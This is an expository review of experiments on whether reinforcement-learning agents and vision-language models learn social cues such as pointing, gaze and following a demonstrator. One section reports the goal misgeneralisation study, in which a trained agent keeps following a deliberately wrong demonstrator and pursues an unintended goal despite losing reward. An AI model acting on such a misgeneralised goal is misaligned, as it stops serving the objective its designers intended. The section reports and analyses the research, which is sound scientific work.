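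The peer can serve as the equivalent of the absent-minded adult by moving its arm without addressing the agent. It looks elsewhere while its arm swings toward one of two boxes, and the apple is equally likely to be in either. The experiment by Melis and colleagues suggests counting only episodes in which the raised arm was in the agent's view. An agent that did not see the arm will also fail to follow it, and may wrongly seem to have recognised the movement as accidental.

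### An agent that must not be seen

In the SocialAI study, the agent had to eat an apple without being seen by the peer. The task was based on a 2001 experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello, in which a low-ranking chimpanzee took food only if the food was hidden from a dominant one.

The agent that could see its peer did better than one whose peer was hidden, but worse than one that was alone in the room. The group did eight runs of each, in rooms with and without obstacles.

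The group hid the peer throughout training, and not just in the test. Hiding the peer from a trained agent shows how much that agent relies on seeing it, while training an agent without the peer shows how well any agent could learn to do with the other information in the room. In rooms with obstacles, for example, an agent could learn to eat whenever there were walls around the apple, since the peer would often be unable to see it there. The comparison with agents trained without the peer shows that such a habit did not entirely account for the success rate that looked like an understanding of what others see.

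The agent therefore used the peer's position or gaze, and *The SocialAI school* concludes that the agent partly infers the peer's field of view. That conclusion may be too strong for rooms without obstacles, where the peer sees a rectangle of squares in front of it and a rule like "eat when the peer is facing away" would be right much of the time. Obstacles change the shape of the visible area from room to room, so a simple rule would work less well.

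It is also unclear how far short the agent fell, because the agent used as the upper limit had the room to itself and could eat the apple immediately. Even an agent that knew what the peer could see would sometimes have to wait, and would get nothing if the peer kept watching for 80 steps. A fairer upper limit would come from an agent that still has to avoid the peer but receives an extra number that indicates whether the peer can see it. The gap between the two agents would then measure only the difficulty of working out whether the peer can see them.

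### Random words before eye contact

Another SocialAI study used the control most similar to the absent-minded adult, although its cues were spoken colours rather than points. Until the agent made eye contact, the peer named the colour of one of the two objects at random. After eye contact, it named the correct colour. The agent had to learn to ignore what the peer said before eye contact, which the researchers treat as a test of joint attention.

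The agent failed to learn this, the group thinks, because the early words were highly misleading: half were correct by accident.

The result is also hard to interpret because half of the early words are correct. An agent that acts on the first colour it hears succeeds in 50% of episodes, and so does an agent that ignores colours and guesses. The experimenter can tell them apart by separating the episodes where the early word was correct from those where it was wrong. The first agent would succeed in all of the former and none of the latter, while the guessing agent would succeed in half of each.

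Adding objects would be a better control. With four objects, a random early word would be correct only a quarter of the time, and acting on it would earn the agent much less reward. Making the early word always wrong would not help, because with two objects the agent could learn to open the other box without making eye contact.

The exploration bonus may also have contributed to the failure. In the ordinary colour task, the agent hears its first colour only after eye contact, so the bonus for new words rewards it for making eye contact. In this study, it hears a colour beforehand. About half the time or more, the correct colour is a repeat, so the agent earns much less for hearing it. The group does not discuss this, but could test it by giving the bonus only for words spoken after eye contact.

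Even if the agent had succeeded, it might not have recognised that the peer was addressing it. The correct colour always came last, so the agent could have succeeded by waiting for a second word and using the latest colour. A better test would have the peer turn away after giving the correct colour and start naming random colours again.

### Why tests of theory of mind invite shortcuts

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others see, know or want. *The SocialAI school* supports its case for generalisation tests by citing a paper on theory-of-mind experiments, *Mind the gap: Challenges of deep learning approaches to theory of mind* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022).

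An agent might pass such experiments with a rule of thumb because it cannot observe what the peer knows. The experimenter has to set up the peer's knowledge through an event the agent can see. If the experimenter always does this in the same way, the agent can learn about the event and ignore what the peer knows.

Suppose the peer sees an apple go into one of two identical boxes, which the agent cannot see into. The boxes are then swapped while the agent watches, and the peer points to one of them. The peer's point is correct if it saw the swap; otherwise, the apple is in the other box. The agent does not know which box holds the apple, so it seems to need a record of what the peer saw to choose correctly.

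If the peer misses the exchange of the boxes only by leaving the room, an agent can succeed every time by following the rule "open the other box if the peer went out". The experimenter can test for this rule with two more kinds of episode. In one, the peer stays in the room but faces the wall during the exchange. In the other, it leaves and returns before the exchange. An agent that uses the rule gets both wrong, while one that keeps track of what the peer saw gets both right.

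If the experimenter adds these episodes to the training, the agent may learn a separate rule for each kind. A new test would then need a third way for the peer to miss the exchange, such as an obstacle that blocks its view. Behavioural tests alone can never rule out every shortcut, but each new one rules out some. An agent that passes more varied tests would need a longer list of special rules, which training is less likely to have produced.

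### Looking inside the network

Experimenters can also examine the network itself. The SocialAI agent carries 128 numbers from one step to the next as its memory. A probe is a small, separate model that predicts something about the situation from these numbers. To find out whether the memory contains the side the peer is pointing to, the experimenter would record the 128 numbers, h, in a few thousand episodes, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

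P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

matches the true side as closely as possible. The probe should then predict the side in episodes that were not part of the fitting.

Probing the agent's memory could help explain its failure on the doors. Suppose the agent sees the pointing gesture but still picks a door at random. If a probe can read the indicated side from its memory, the agent registered the gesture but did not use it. If no probe can, the information may have been lost, or it may be stored in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

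A successful probe is weak evidence on its own, because the network may encode the arm's direction without that affecting what the agent does. The direction is part of the network's input, and even an untrained network would probably pass some of it on. The experimenter should therefore fit the same kind of probe to an untrained network and look for a clear difference.

Altering the memory is a stronger test. The smallest change that reverses the probe's answer while keeping its confidence the same is

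h′ = h − 2 × (w · h + b) / (w · w) × w

The experimenter makes this change to the agent's memory just after the peer points left, then lets the agent continue. If the agent goes to the right-hand box, the altered part of the memory influences its choice. A change of the same size in a random direction should have little effect. If it has just as much effect, the original change merely disrupted the network.

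The same method could test more directly than behaviour can whether the agent has learned separate habits or a general rule. The experimenter would fit the probe only in rooms with boxes, then use it to alter the agent's memory in rooms with levers. If the agent switches levers, its responses to boxes and levers depend at least partly on the same internal processing. If altering the memory changes the agent's choice only in rooms with boxes, the agent may have a separate habit for each object, or may store the same rule slightly differently for each.

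A large change can put the memory into a state that never occurs in practice, and the agent's reaction may then be weak evidence of how it normally works. The experimenter also has to decide what the probe should look for. A probe meant to detect "the peer did not see the exchange" might instead detect "the peer left the room" if the two always occurred together in the episodes used to fit it. The episodes that separate the two in the behavioural test are needed here too.

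*The SocialAI school* reports its agents' behavior but does not examine their memories. Other researchers have examined the agent described in the next section and found individual neurons that respond to a demonstrator. Good evidence that an agent makes an inference about a pointing peer would be a single pattern in its memory that appears whenever the peer misses the exchange, whether the peer left, faced the wall or had its view blocked. Reversing that pattern should also make the agent switch boxes. An agent could follow a separate rule for each case without having a common pattern.

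## Following a demonstrator in new worlds

The best evidence that agents can transfer a learned social skill comes from experiments with demonstrators, partners that perform the task in view of the agent. Two groups trained agents to follow a demonstrator, and the agents then did so in worlds they had never seen. One of these agents could repeat the route after the demonstrator had gone. But it also followed a demonstrator that was always wrong, which makes it less clear what the agent had learned.

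### Learning by predicting what comes next

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a grid-world game called Goal Cycle, in which an agent must repeatedly visit three identical tiles in a hidden order. It earns 1 point for the first tile it enters and for each later tile in the correct order, and loses 1.5 points for a wrong one. Guessing the second tile at random therefore loses 0.25 points on average. The result reveals the order for the rest of the episode, so guessing is worthwhile for an agent that has learned to use this information. An agent that has not yet learned this scores better by stopping after one tile.

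Two demonstrators shared the room with the agent. Like the agent, they did not know the order in advance, but the researchers had already trained them to find it by trial and error. The demonstrators turned from red to blue as they collected reward and back to red after a penalty, so the agent could see which one was doing well.

Ordinary PPO agents did not learn from the demonstrators. In every run, they stopped after one tile, just like agents trained alone. The researchers explain this with the basic formula for updating a policy, which adds up, over the steps of an episode,

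∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Rₜ

The first factor is the change to the network that would make action aₜ more probable in situation sₜ, and Rₜ is the reward the agent collects afterwards. If an agent watches a good demonstration but earns no reward in that episode, every Rₜ is zero and the network does not change.

The researchers therefore also trained the agent to predict the next image it would see from the current image and its own action. To predict well, the network has to anticipate where the demonstrators will go, though the task does not require the agent to copy them. The network learns from its prediction errors even when the agent earns no reward.

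With the prediction task, most of the five runs eventually scored higher than the demonstrators, while others never learned the game. The successful agents waited while the demonstrators found the order and took the penalties for wrong tiles, then followed the demonstrators. Reconstructing the current image instead of predicting the next one also helped, but less. When the researchers removed the penalties, the agents did not learn to rely on the demonstrators.

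The researchers then moved the agents, without further training, to three new environments with new demonstrators. One had four tiles, which allow six possible cycles instead of two. The others were a set of four rooms and a maze, each with a single goal that walls could hide from view. The agents did better than agents trained alone and agents trained to reproduce recorded demonstrations. With four tiles and in the maze, they also did better than their original demonstrators. With four tiles, those demonstrators scored far below zero because they kept entering the tiles in the wrong order. In a further maze test, two partners that moved at random joined the demonstrators, and the agents still did better than the comparison agents.

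A rule like "follow the other agent, preferably a blue one" could produce all of these results. The rule is useful and clearly worked beyond the training environment.

Agents that always trained with demonstrators came to depend on them and stopped exploring when alone. In one run, the agent was alone in 75% of episodes during the later part of training. It could then both follow demonstrators and explore alone, and it did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

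### A hidden order in three dimensions

A group at DeepMind turned Goal Cycle into a three-dimensional game with hills, obstacles and coloured spheres. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022) is the preprint describing the agent, and *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) is the journal version.

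The agent earns 1 point for the first sphere and for each later sphere in the correct order, and loses 1 point for a wrong one. The software draws the positions and the order at random for every episode. Since the agent can start anywhere in a cycle, n spheres allow (n − 1)! different cycles. Two of them earn reward, the chosen order and its reverse, so an agent that picks a cycle at random is right with probability

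2 / (n − 1)!

This is 1 in 3 for four spheres, 1 in 12 for five and 1 in 60 for six.

The demonstrator is a scripted bot with access to the order. The agent senses its surroundings through a 14 by 14 grid of rays. Each ray gives the type and distance of the object it hits and, for spheres, the colour. The agent also observes its own reward.

### What the agent needed in order to learn

The researchers name five ingredients besides the neural network itself:

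- Memory: the SocialAI agents had this too.
- A demonstrator: without one, the agent would have to find the order by itself.
- Dropout of the demonstrator: at every step, the demonstrator vanishes or reappears with a small probability, so the agent gains by remembering what it saw.
- An attention loss: during training, the network also has to predict the demonstrator's position relative to its own. The agent does not receive the true position as an input, so it can do without this information in a test.
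- Automatic domain randomisation: the software widens the range of worlds as the agent improves and narrows it if the agent stops learning from the demonstrator.

They then removed the ingredients one at a time, with ten runs for each version.

| What the researchers removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator | The agent avoided the spheres and scored zero |
| Memory | Scored zero |
| Attention loss | Scored zero, apparently treating the demonstrator as background noise |
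| Dropout | Learned to follow, but could not continue alone |
| Gradual widening of the range of worlds | Succeeded in only some of the complex worlds |
| Range of worlds, with training only in the hardest ones | Hardly learned |

The result without memory is a little surprising, since an agent should not need memory to follow a demonstrator it can see. Part of the reason may be that the 14 rays are spread over a full circle, so neighbouring rays are more than two metres apart at a distance of five metres. The demonstrator could easily slip between them, and an agent without memory would lose track of it each time.

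Widening the range of worlds also kept the demonstrator useful. When the researchers trained an agent only in small, flat worlds with four spheres, it first learned to follow the demonstrator, then to remember the demonstration, and finally to work out the order of the spheres by experiment, without the demonstrator. This last strategy earned the most reward, but an agent that ignores demonstrators can't be used to study learning from them. In a run where the worlds gradually got larger, the agent kept relying on the demonstrator.

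### Why the order has to be hidden

The Cultural General Intelligence Team argues that reinforcement learning cannot produce this kind of copying in a fully observed, tabular world where the demonstrator's behaviour does not affect the agent's reward. "Fully observed" means that the agent sees everything that determines its reward. "Tabular" means that it stores a separate value for every action in every state in a table, instead of using a neural network.

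Suppose the two boxes from the pointing experiments had glass lids, so the agent could see the apple. When the apple is on the left, the best action is to go left, whether the peer points left, points right or does nothing. The agent learns a separate value for each of these states, but the values end up equal because the peer doesn't affect the reward. The agent therefore has no reason to respond to the peer.

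Two of these assumptions do not hold in the DeepMind game. The agent cannot see the correct order, so the demonstrator's route gives it information it lacks. The agent also uses a neural network, which responds to similar states in similar ways, so what it learns in one world can affect what it does in another.

A demonstrator can be useful even if it starts without private information. In the experiments by Ndousse and colleagues, the demonstrators began each episode knowing no more than the agent did, but once they had found the order by trial and error, the agent could learn it by watching them.

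### Measuring what the demonstrator contributes

In the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, the researchers define cultural transmission as the extent to which an agent can improve its score during and after a demonstrator's presence. They measure it in held-out tasks as

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the demonstrator's score. The three A values are the agent's scores when the demonstrator stays for the whole episode (A_full), leaves halfway through (A_half) or never appears (A_solo). Suppose the demonstrator scores 20:

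| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the order by itself | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows perfectly, remembers nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers perfectly | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows and remembers moderately well | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.75 |

The second and fourth agents get the same value although they have learned different things, a weakness acknowledged in the preprint. The metric averages two gains from the cue, so it's best to report the three scores as well.

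The metric also cannot show whether the agent is selective about whom it follows. The demonstrator in these evaluations always knows the correct order, so an agent that would follow anyone gets a perfect score.

### New worlds and a human demonstrator

For the main held-out tests, a team member who knew the correct order played each task, and the researchers replayed the recorded movements as the demonstrator. The agent had trained only with bots. In flat worlds with four spheres, it reached a CT of 0.85 by the end of one representative training run. Its score was lower with five spheres.

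The researchers also varied the worlds and games one feature at a time, using a bot that left halfway through the episode. They divided the agent's score for the whole episode by the bot's score for the first half. An agent that follows perfectly but forgets everything gets 1, and one that also remembers perfectly gets 2.

The agent remembered the order of the spheres perfectly in flat worlds with five spheres, the number it had trained with. It also remembered well with four spheres, and with six if the correct route did not cross itself. When the route with six spheres crossed itself several times, the agent could still follow the demonstrator perfectly but remembered the route less well. Its score fell below 1 in worlds where both the terrain and the obstacles were more complex than anything in training.

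In another test, the demonstrator stayed for 900 steps, then left the agent alone for the next 8,100. The agent kept scoring well for several thousand steps, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800. An agent trained without dropout could not continue when the demonstrator left.

These tests rule out a memorised route, since the positions and the order were new. They do not show whether the agent remembers the order of the spheres within an episode or just the path it took. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres when the demonstrator leaves while keeping the order the same. An agent that remembers the order would adjust its path, while one that remembers the path would go to the wrong places. They also note that they used recordings of only one person, so the results do not show how well the agent would follow people in general.

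### Two equally good routes

An agent could score higher when a demonstrator is present without learning the order from it. Seeing another player might simply prompt the agent to start exploring. To test this, the researchers borrowed a method that studies of animal imitation have used since a 1965 experiment with budgerigars. The experimenter chooses a task with two equally good solutions, shows each animal one of them and records which one it uses.

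In this game, the correct order and its reverse earn the same reward. If the agent worked out the order by itself, it should match the demonstrator's direction about half the time. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle that the agent completed went in the demonstrator's direction.

This is very strong evidence that the agent got its route from the demonstrator, but not that it knew why the route was worth copying. The researchers found early signs that it did not know. When the demonstrator took a wrong route and then vanished, the agent kept repeating that route alone.

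### Neurons for the partner and the spheres

The researchers also trained a probe to predict from the agent's memory whether the demonstrator was present. They identified the neuron that the probe relied on most and called it the social neuron. In an episode plotted in DeepMind's (2022) summary of the work, the neuron's activation jumped when the demonstrator disappeared and settled at around 0.15.

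The probe worked much better on agents trained with the attention loss than on one trained without it. This is not very surprising, because the loss trains the network to track where the demonstrator is. The neuron shows that the agent registers a partner, but not that it represents what the partner knows or wants.

A second neuron was active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, regardless of whether the sphere gave a reward or the demonstrator was present. Such a neuron could help the agent keep track of its place in the cycle.

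### A demonstrator that is always wrong

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the same agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. If the correct order of five spheres is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, for example, the bot can visit them in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, where no two successive spheres are neighbours in the correct cycle. An agent that follows it through 20 spheres gains 1 point and loses 19, for a total of −18.

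The agent followed the anti-expert and kept losing points. Its average score over 100 test episodes was far below that of a random policy. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1.

The agent receives its reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. Ideally, it would have followed the anti-expert to the second sphere, detected the penalty and started looking for the correct order by itself.

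Shah and colleagues contrast the anti-expert test with one in which they flipped the agent's observations upside down. That was a failure of capability, since the agent could no longer find its way around and got stuck in one place, doing nothing coherent. With the anti-expert, the agent still dodged obstacles and reached one sphere after another, but it behaved as if its goal were to follow its partner, although training had always rewarded visiting the spheres in the correct order. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation.

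By their definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model is capable of the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal instead. A model is capable of a task in a given setting if a little extra training is enough for it to do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without such training. The definition does not require the agent's network to represent a goal.

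The agent may not fully meet this definition. To succeed with an anti-expert, it would have to find the correct order alone, and the original researchers report that it could not solve the task without a demonstrator. Shah and colleagues do not report whether a little extra training would have taught it to solve the task alone. The failure may therefore partly reflect a lack of capability.

The agent probably lost so many points because training never gave it a reason to stop following. Every demonstrator it had trained with was nearly perfect, so "follow the partner" and "follow the partner as long as doing so earns points" led to the same reward. A lack of skill at finding the order does not explain the losses, because the agent could have avoided most of them by standing still after the first penalty.

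The earlier results still hold after the anti-expert test, since the agent did transfer a skill to new worlds. It could follow a partner and repeat its route, but the skill did not include judging whether the partner was worth following.

### Training with unreliable partners

Bhoopchand and colleagues describe the agent's copying of wrong routes as misgeneralisation, which they consider unsurprising given the demonstrators it trained with. They suggest training it with a variety of demonstrators, including some that make mistakes and some that pursue other goals, so that it might learn whom to copy and when to explore alone.

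A simple example shows how this changes the incentive. Suppose a correct demonstrator leads the agent to 20 points and a wrong one to −18. If 10% of the demonstrators are wrong, an agent that always follows averages

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−18) = 16.2

An agent that stops after the first penalty gets 0 with a wrong demonstrator, so it averages 18. If it then finds the correct order alone, it scores higher. When no demonstrators are wrong, both policies average 20, so the agent gains nothing by being selective.

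Occasional clumsiness in a demonstrator would probably not have the same effect. When the researchers made the bot's movements noisy in a test, the original agent still found and remembered the route with up to 30% noise, even though it had never seen a noisy demonstrator before. A clumsy demonstrator is still worth following because it heads for the correct sphere most of the time. To learn to be selective, an agent needs demonstrators that would reduce its reward if it followed them.

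Shah and colleagues tested the effect of more varied training in a different game, CoinRun, in which the agent has to reach a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, the agent learned to run to the end and typically ignored a coin placed elsewhere. When the coin's position varied over the last 20% of the level, the agent learned to go to the coin wherever it was.

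This is encouraging, but CoinRun has no partner, and it may be harder to anticipate all the ways a partner can be wrong. For example, if the unreliable bots in training also moved more slowly, the agent could learn to distrust slow partners. The test should therefore include a kind of unreliable partner the agent has not met in training.

### Simple cues without inference about minds

An agent may not need to infer anything about a partner's mind to succeed in a changed world. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated learners that used a demonstrator in very simple ways. The learners searched for rewards on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, first for 10 episodes with a demonstrator that already knew the grid, then for another 10 alone. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times with different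 layouts.

Some learners mixed their own policy with a tendency to move toward the demonstrator:

π = (1 − ω) × π_own + ω × π_toward

The weight ω determines how strongly the demonstrator influences the learner. When other learners saw the demonstrator take an action in a given square, they added a fixed bonus to the value of that action in that square. Neither kind of learner modeled what the demonstrator knew or wanted.

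The researchers applied each method to both model-free and model-based learners. Only the model-based learners built a map of where each action leads, and they used it to practise in simulation.

All of these learners did better than learners without a demonstrator as long as the demonstrator was present. The differences appeared after it left:

| Learner | Performance after the demonstrator left |
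|---|---|
| Bonus for observed actions, with or without a map | Stayed stable |
| Moved toward the demonstrator, with a map | Kept improving and ended up best |
| Moved toward the demonstrator, without a map | Fell below learners that had never had a demonstrator |

In a second experiment, the researchers swapped two of the rewards when the demonstrator left. The learners with a map recovered, but performance collapsed again for the one that had moved toward the demonstrator without building a map. Keßler and colleagues also report that the benefits extended to new starting positions.

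The learners with a map did well because following the demonstrator took them to useful parts of the grid, where they learned the layout for themselves. Their final maps were closer to the demonstrator's than those of comparable learners that had no demonstrator. Someone who saw only the final maps might conclude that the learners had inferred what the demonstrator knew.

These results support lean explanations of social learning. They aren't evidence that reward teaches an agent to use a social cue, because the researchers built the tendency to follow into the learners and tuned its strength in advance. The learners generalised only their knowledge of one grid, whereas the DeepMind agent applied a learned way of using demonstrators to new worlds.

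### From following to pointing

Following a demonstrator is easier than following a point in one important way, because the demonstrator goes to the correct place itself and an agent can succeed by staying close to it. The chimpanzees that chose the box nearest the finger used a similar rule. When a peer points, it may stay where it is, and the agent has to work out which object lies along the arm.

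These tests also introduced fewer new elements than the two-door test. The worlds, routes and demonstrators changed, but the agent always used spheres by moving into them. An agent could handle every test with the single habit of following its partner into spheres, so the tests don't show whether it can apply a social cue to a new kind of object. The SocialAI imitation study did include a new object, and its agents failed to learn from the demonstration.

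Still, some of the training methods could help with pointing. Experimenters could add an attention loss that trains the network to predict either the direction of the peer's arm or the object the peer is pointing at. Predicting the object would come close to teaching the agent the answer, so they would have to exclude the held-out object from this training too. They could also make the peer disappear after it points, which would reward the agent for remembering the cue.

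The DeepMind method does not apply directly to the two-box room. Bhoopchand and colleagues note that the method assumes a world without irreversible mistakes. In the two-box room, one wrong choice locks both boxes. An agent learns that its peer is unreliable only when it is too late to use the information, so the room cannot support a proper anti-expert test.

A longer episode would solve this problem. The agent could face ten pairs of boxes in a row, with its reward included in what it observes, while the peer always points at the empty box. With only two boxes, a point that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because the agent can open the other box. An agent that uses its reward to judge the peer could fail once or twice and then get the remaining apples, while one that has only learned to follow the arm would get none. Since the agent already knows how to open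 either box, a failure would be harder to blame on a missing skill than it was with the spheres.

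## Agents built on pretrained language and vision models

The agents described so far started as networks with random weights, so whatever they learned about partners came from the rooms they trained in. Many newer agents start from a pretrained model, a neural network that has already learned from a very large collection of human text and often images. This collection includes many examples of people pointing. If such an agent follows a peer's point to a new object, it may have had this ability before it received any reward, so its success does not show that reinforcement learning taught it the cue.

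### Testing the same model before and after

Pretraining also makes it hard to hold out situations for testing transfer. An experimenter can keep doors, for example, out of the reward training, but not out of the text and images the model learned from earlier. This is much like studying an infant without a record of what it has seen.

The best remedy is to test the same model on the held-out cue twice, before and after the reward training.

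| Held-out score before | Held-out score after | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Pretraining supplied the skill |
| Near chance | Near chance | The training taught habits for the practised objects, or nothing |
| High | Near chance | The training replaced a general skill with a narrow habit |
| Near chance | High | The training taught the cue, or taught the model to use what it already had |

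Even a rise from chance to a high score needs checking, because a change in the prompt can have a similar effect. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, gave a language model conversations and asked it to list the characters who knew a certain fact or could answer a certain question. The untrained model scored 29.6%, or 43.0% when told to reason step by step first. Seven versions trained with reinforcement learning on other tasks, which also had to write out their reasoning, scored between 40.9% and 45.9%. Training therefore made almost no difference compared with the step-by-step prompt alone, though it would look successful if compared only with the 29.6% score.

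A model may also improve at following points for some reason other than being rewarded for it. A common training method for language models, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and makes the answers with above-average reward more probable. According to *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), models can improve substantially at mathematics even when the rewards are spurious. An experimenter could therefore train a second copy of the model for the same length of time with rewards that do not depend on whether it follows the point. If this copy improves as much on the held-out cue, the reward for following points was not the cause.

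### GPT-4 and the coloured boxes

The SocialAI software can describe its rooms in words, which lets a language model act in them. In one such experiment, a peer names the colour of the correct box at the start of the episode, and the model does not have to make eye contact first. The model receives text describing, for example, a closed brown box one step ahead and one step to the left, and a peer who has said "brown". It then outputs an action such as "turn left".

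*The SocialAI school* reports results for gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. The researchers put a few complete episodes they had played themselves into the prompt as examples. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, and the model's weights did not change.

When given examples of the same two-box task, GPT-4 got the apple in 75% of 20 rooms. The researchers then followed the design of the doors test and replaced these examples with episodes with other objects, such as doors and levers, and episodes with a single box and no peer. GPT-4 succeeded in 55% of 20 rooms with the new examples, and the researchers concluded that it was choosing a box at random.

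| Examples in the prompt | Successes | Probability of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | 15 of 20 | 0.02 |
| Other tasks | 11 of 20 | 0.41 |

GPT-4's 75% score is fairly good evidence that it used the peer's word, though slightly weaker because GPT-4 was the best of six language models. If six competent guessers had each played 20 rooms, there would have been a 12% chance that at least one got at least 15 right. The actual chance of such a lucky score was probably smaller, because the other five models scored 25% or less and so were not competent guessers.

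GPT-4's scores on the familiar and new tasks do not differ reliably, so they do not establish that it could use the cue in the familiar task but not in the new one. Fisher's exact test, which compares two success rates in small samples, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.32. A model with a true success rate of 65% on both tasks would get 15 or more right in about a quarter of such tests, and 11 or fewer in about another quarter.

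The researchers seem to have used the same 20 rooms both times, which would allow a more sensitive room-by-room comparison. But even in the case most favourable to finding a difference, where GPT-4 failed in four rooms it had previously solved and did at least as well in all the others, the p-value would be 0.125. Detecting a true difference between 75% and 55% would take about 90 rooms per condition at the usual 80% power.

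Even if the model had clearly succeeded, it could have done so by matching words. The peer says "brown" and the room's description contains "brown box", so the model could head for whatever the text describes with the peer's word. This rule works for any object, much like the directional rule for pointing, and requires no inference about the peer.

The researchers present the experiment mainly as a demonstration of their software. We cannot infer from its results how a 2026 model would perform, and more recent studies have mostly tested other skills.

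### Finding what a hand points at

For *Beyond Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 15,338 first-person images of a hand pointing at something. About 39% are real photographs taken with smart glasses, and the rest are wholly or partly artificial. A model receives the image, the position of the hand and a vague phrase such as "this object", and must draw a box around the target. In a second task, it answers a question about the target, such as what a boy is wearing. The table shows results for the real photographs. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the true one.

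| | Found the target | Answered the question correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.1% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.8% | 44.4% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 42.7% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 29.6% | 39.3% |

The targets in the collection belong to 140 categories, so the best models are unlikely to have learned a separate response to pointing for each one. But they may not be following the direction of the finger. The images contain 2.8 candidate objects on average, so a model that drew an accurate box around one of them at random would be right a little more than a third of the time. It would do better by choosing the object closest to the hand, as the chimpanzees did, or the one in the middle of the picture. An experimenter could check whether the models follow the finger by photographing the same objects several times and moving only the hand.

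Li and colleagues also had Qwen3-VL work out the direction of the hand, extend a line from it, and then compare the objects along the line with the phrase. With these fixed steps, the model found the target in 81.8% of the real photographs, so it seems able to use the hand better than it does by default.

Applying a directional rule to real images requires choosing which line to follow. Eyiokur, Yaman and colleagues (2025) report in *CAPE* that the target often lies on the line from the head through the fingertip, but is sometimes closer to the line from the wrist through the fingertip, so they combine two models. *VistaRef* (2026) describes a specialised system that locates the root and tip of the hand and searches along the ray they define. The designers built the directional rule into both systems, so they provide little evidence about whether training alone would produce one.

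### Heads and eyes

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested gaze with much better controls in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*. They took 1,360 photographs of a man at a table, looking at one of two to four objects. In some, his head faced the object, while in others he kept his head still and moved only his eyes to another object. The models chose from a list which object he was looking at.

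The table shows results for photographs in which the man held his head however he liked. The 59 human participants saw an earlier set of roughly equal difficulty.

| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59% | 39% | 28% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The models did so badly because they relied mainly on the direction of the man's head, as shown by the photographs in which his head and eyes pointed different ways. In those photographs, when there were more than two objects on the table, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B chose the object his head faced more often than the one he was looking at. Further analysis found no sign that his eyes influenced their choices. GPT-4o responded somewhat to the eyes, but more to the head. Sharper images did not help GPT-5.2. The researchers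 asked the models to answer without writing out their reasoning, so models that reason first might do better.

Zhang and colleagues think the training data are the most likely cause, because people in internet photographs usually face what they are looking at. Results from two systems with special gaze training, GazeLLE and Moondream2, support this explanation. Both do as well as people on a standard set of internet photographs, but they scored 47% and 41% when there were four objects on the table. They seem to have learned to follow the direction of the head instead of the eyes because the two usually agree, much as the chimpanzees went to the box nearest the finger instead of the one it pointed to.

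The researchers then trained GazeLLE on some of their own photographs and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy when the head and eyes pointed in different directions rose from 15.7% to 34.2%. This was supervised training, not reinforcement learning. The result shows that better examples can reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut, but because the same three people appeared throughout the photographs, it doesn't show that the improvement carries over to new faces.

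### What reward training adds

*GRASP* (Kim, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study of people in videos, comes closer to the before-and-after comparison. The researchers wrote questions about who looks at, points at or hands something to whom, and trained two open models in two stages. In the first, the models learned to write down the relevant gazes and gestures before answering. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, the right format and reasoning that named the right people.

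| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B, before | After | Qwen3.5-9B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP's own test | 38.3% | 50.4% | 43.0% | 52.6% |
| MMSI | 59.7% | 60.1% | 61.6% | 62.1% |
| Online-MMSI | 55.9% | 56.0% | 55.2% | 56.9% |
| TVQA+ | 71.9% | 73.2% | 70.6% | 70.9% |

The models improved by about 10 to 12 percentage points on GRASP's own test and by 0.1 to 1.7 points on three benchmarks that were not part of the training. Kim and colleagues call this generalisation, but it seems more accurate to say that the training did not make the models worse on other benchmarks. However, these benchmarks are not a good test of transfer, because they contain different questions, such as whom a speaker is addressing or whom a pronoun refers to, and the answers may rarely depend on gestures.

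On GRASP's own test, the largest commercial models were not far ahead of the small ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 37.0%, GPT-5.4 43.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50.5%. Gemini's score may be too high, because the researchers also used Gemini to label the gestures and write the questions.

Researchers who use written stories hold out tasks for testing more deliberately. Sarangi and Salam trained Qwen2.5-7B on each of the seven possible combinations of three collections of theory-of-mind stories. In these stories, characters come and go while others move objects or share information, and the model has to work out who knows or believes what.

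| Collection | Untrained, reasoning step by step | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| FANToM, used in training | 27.0% | 91.5% |
| HiToM, used in training | 44.4% | 82.9% |
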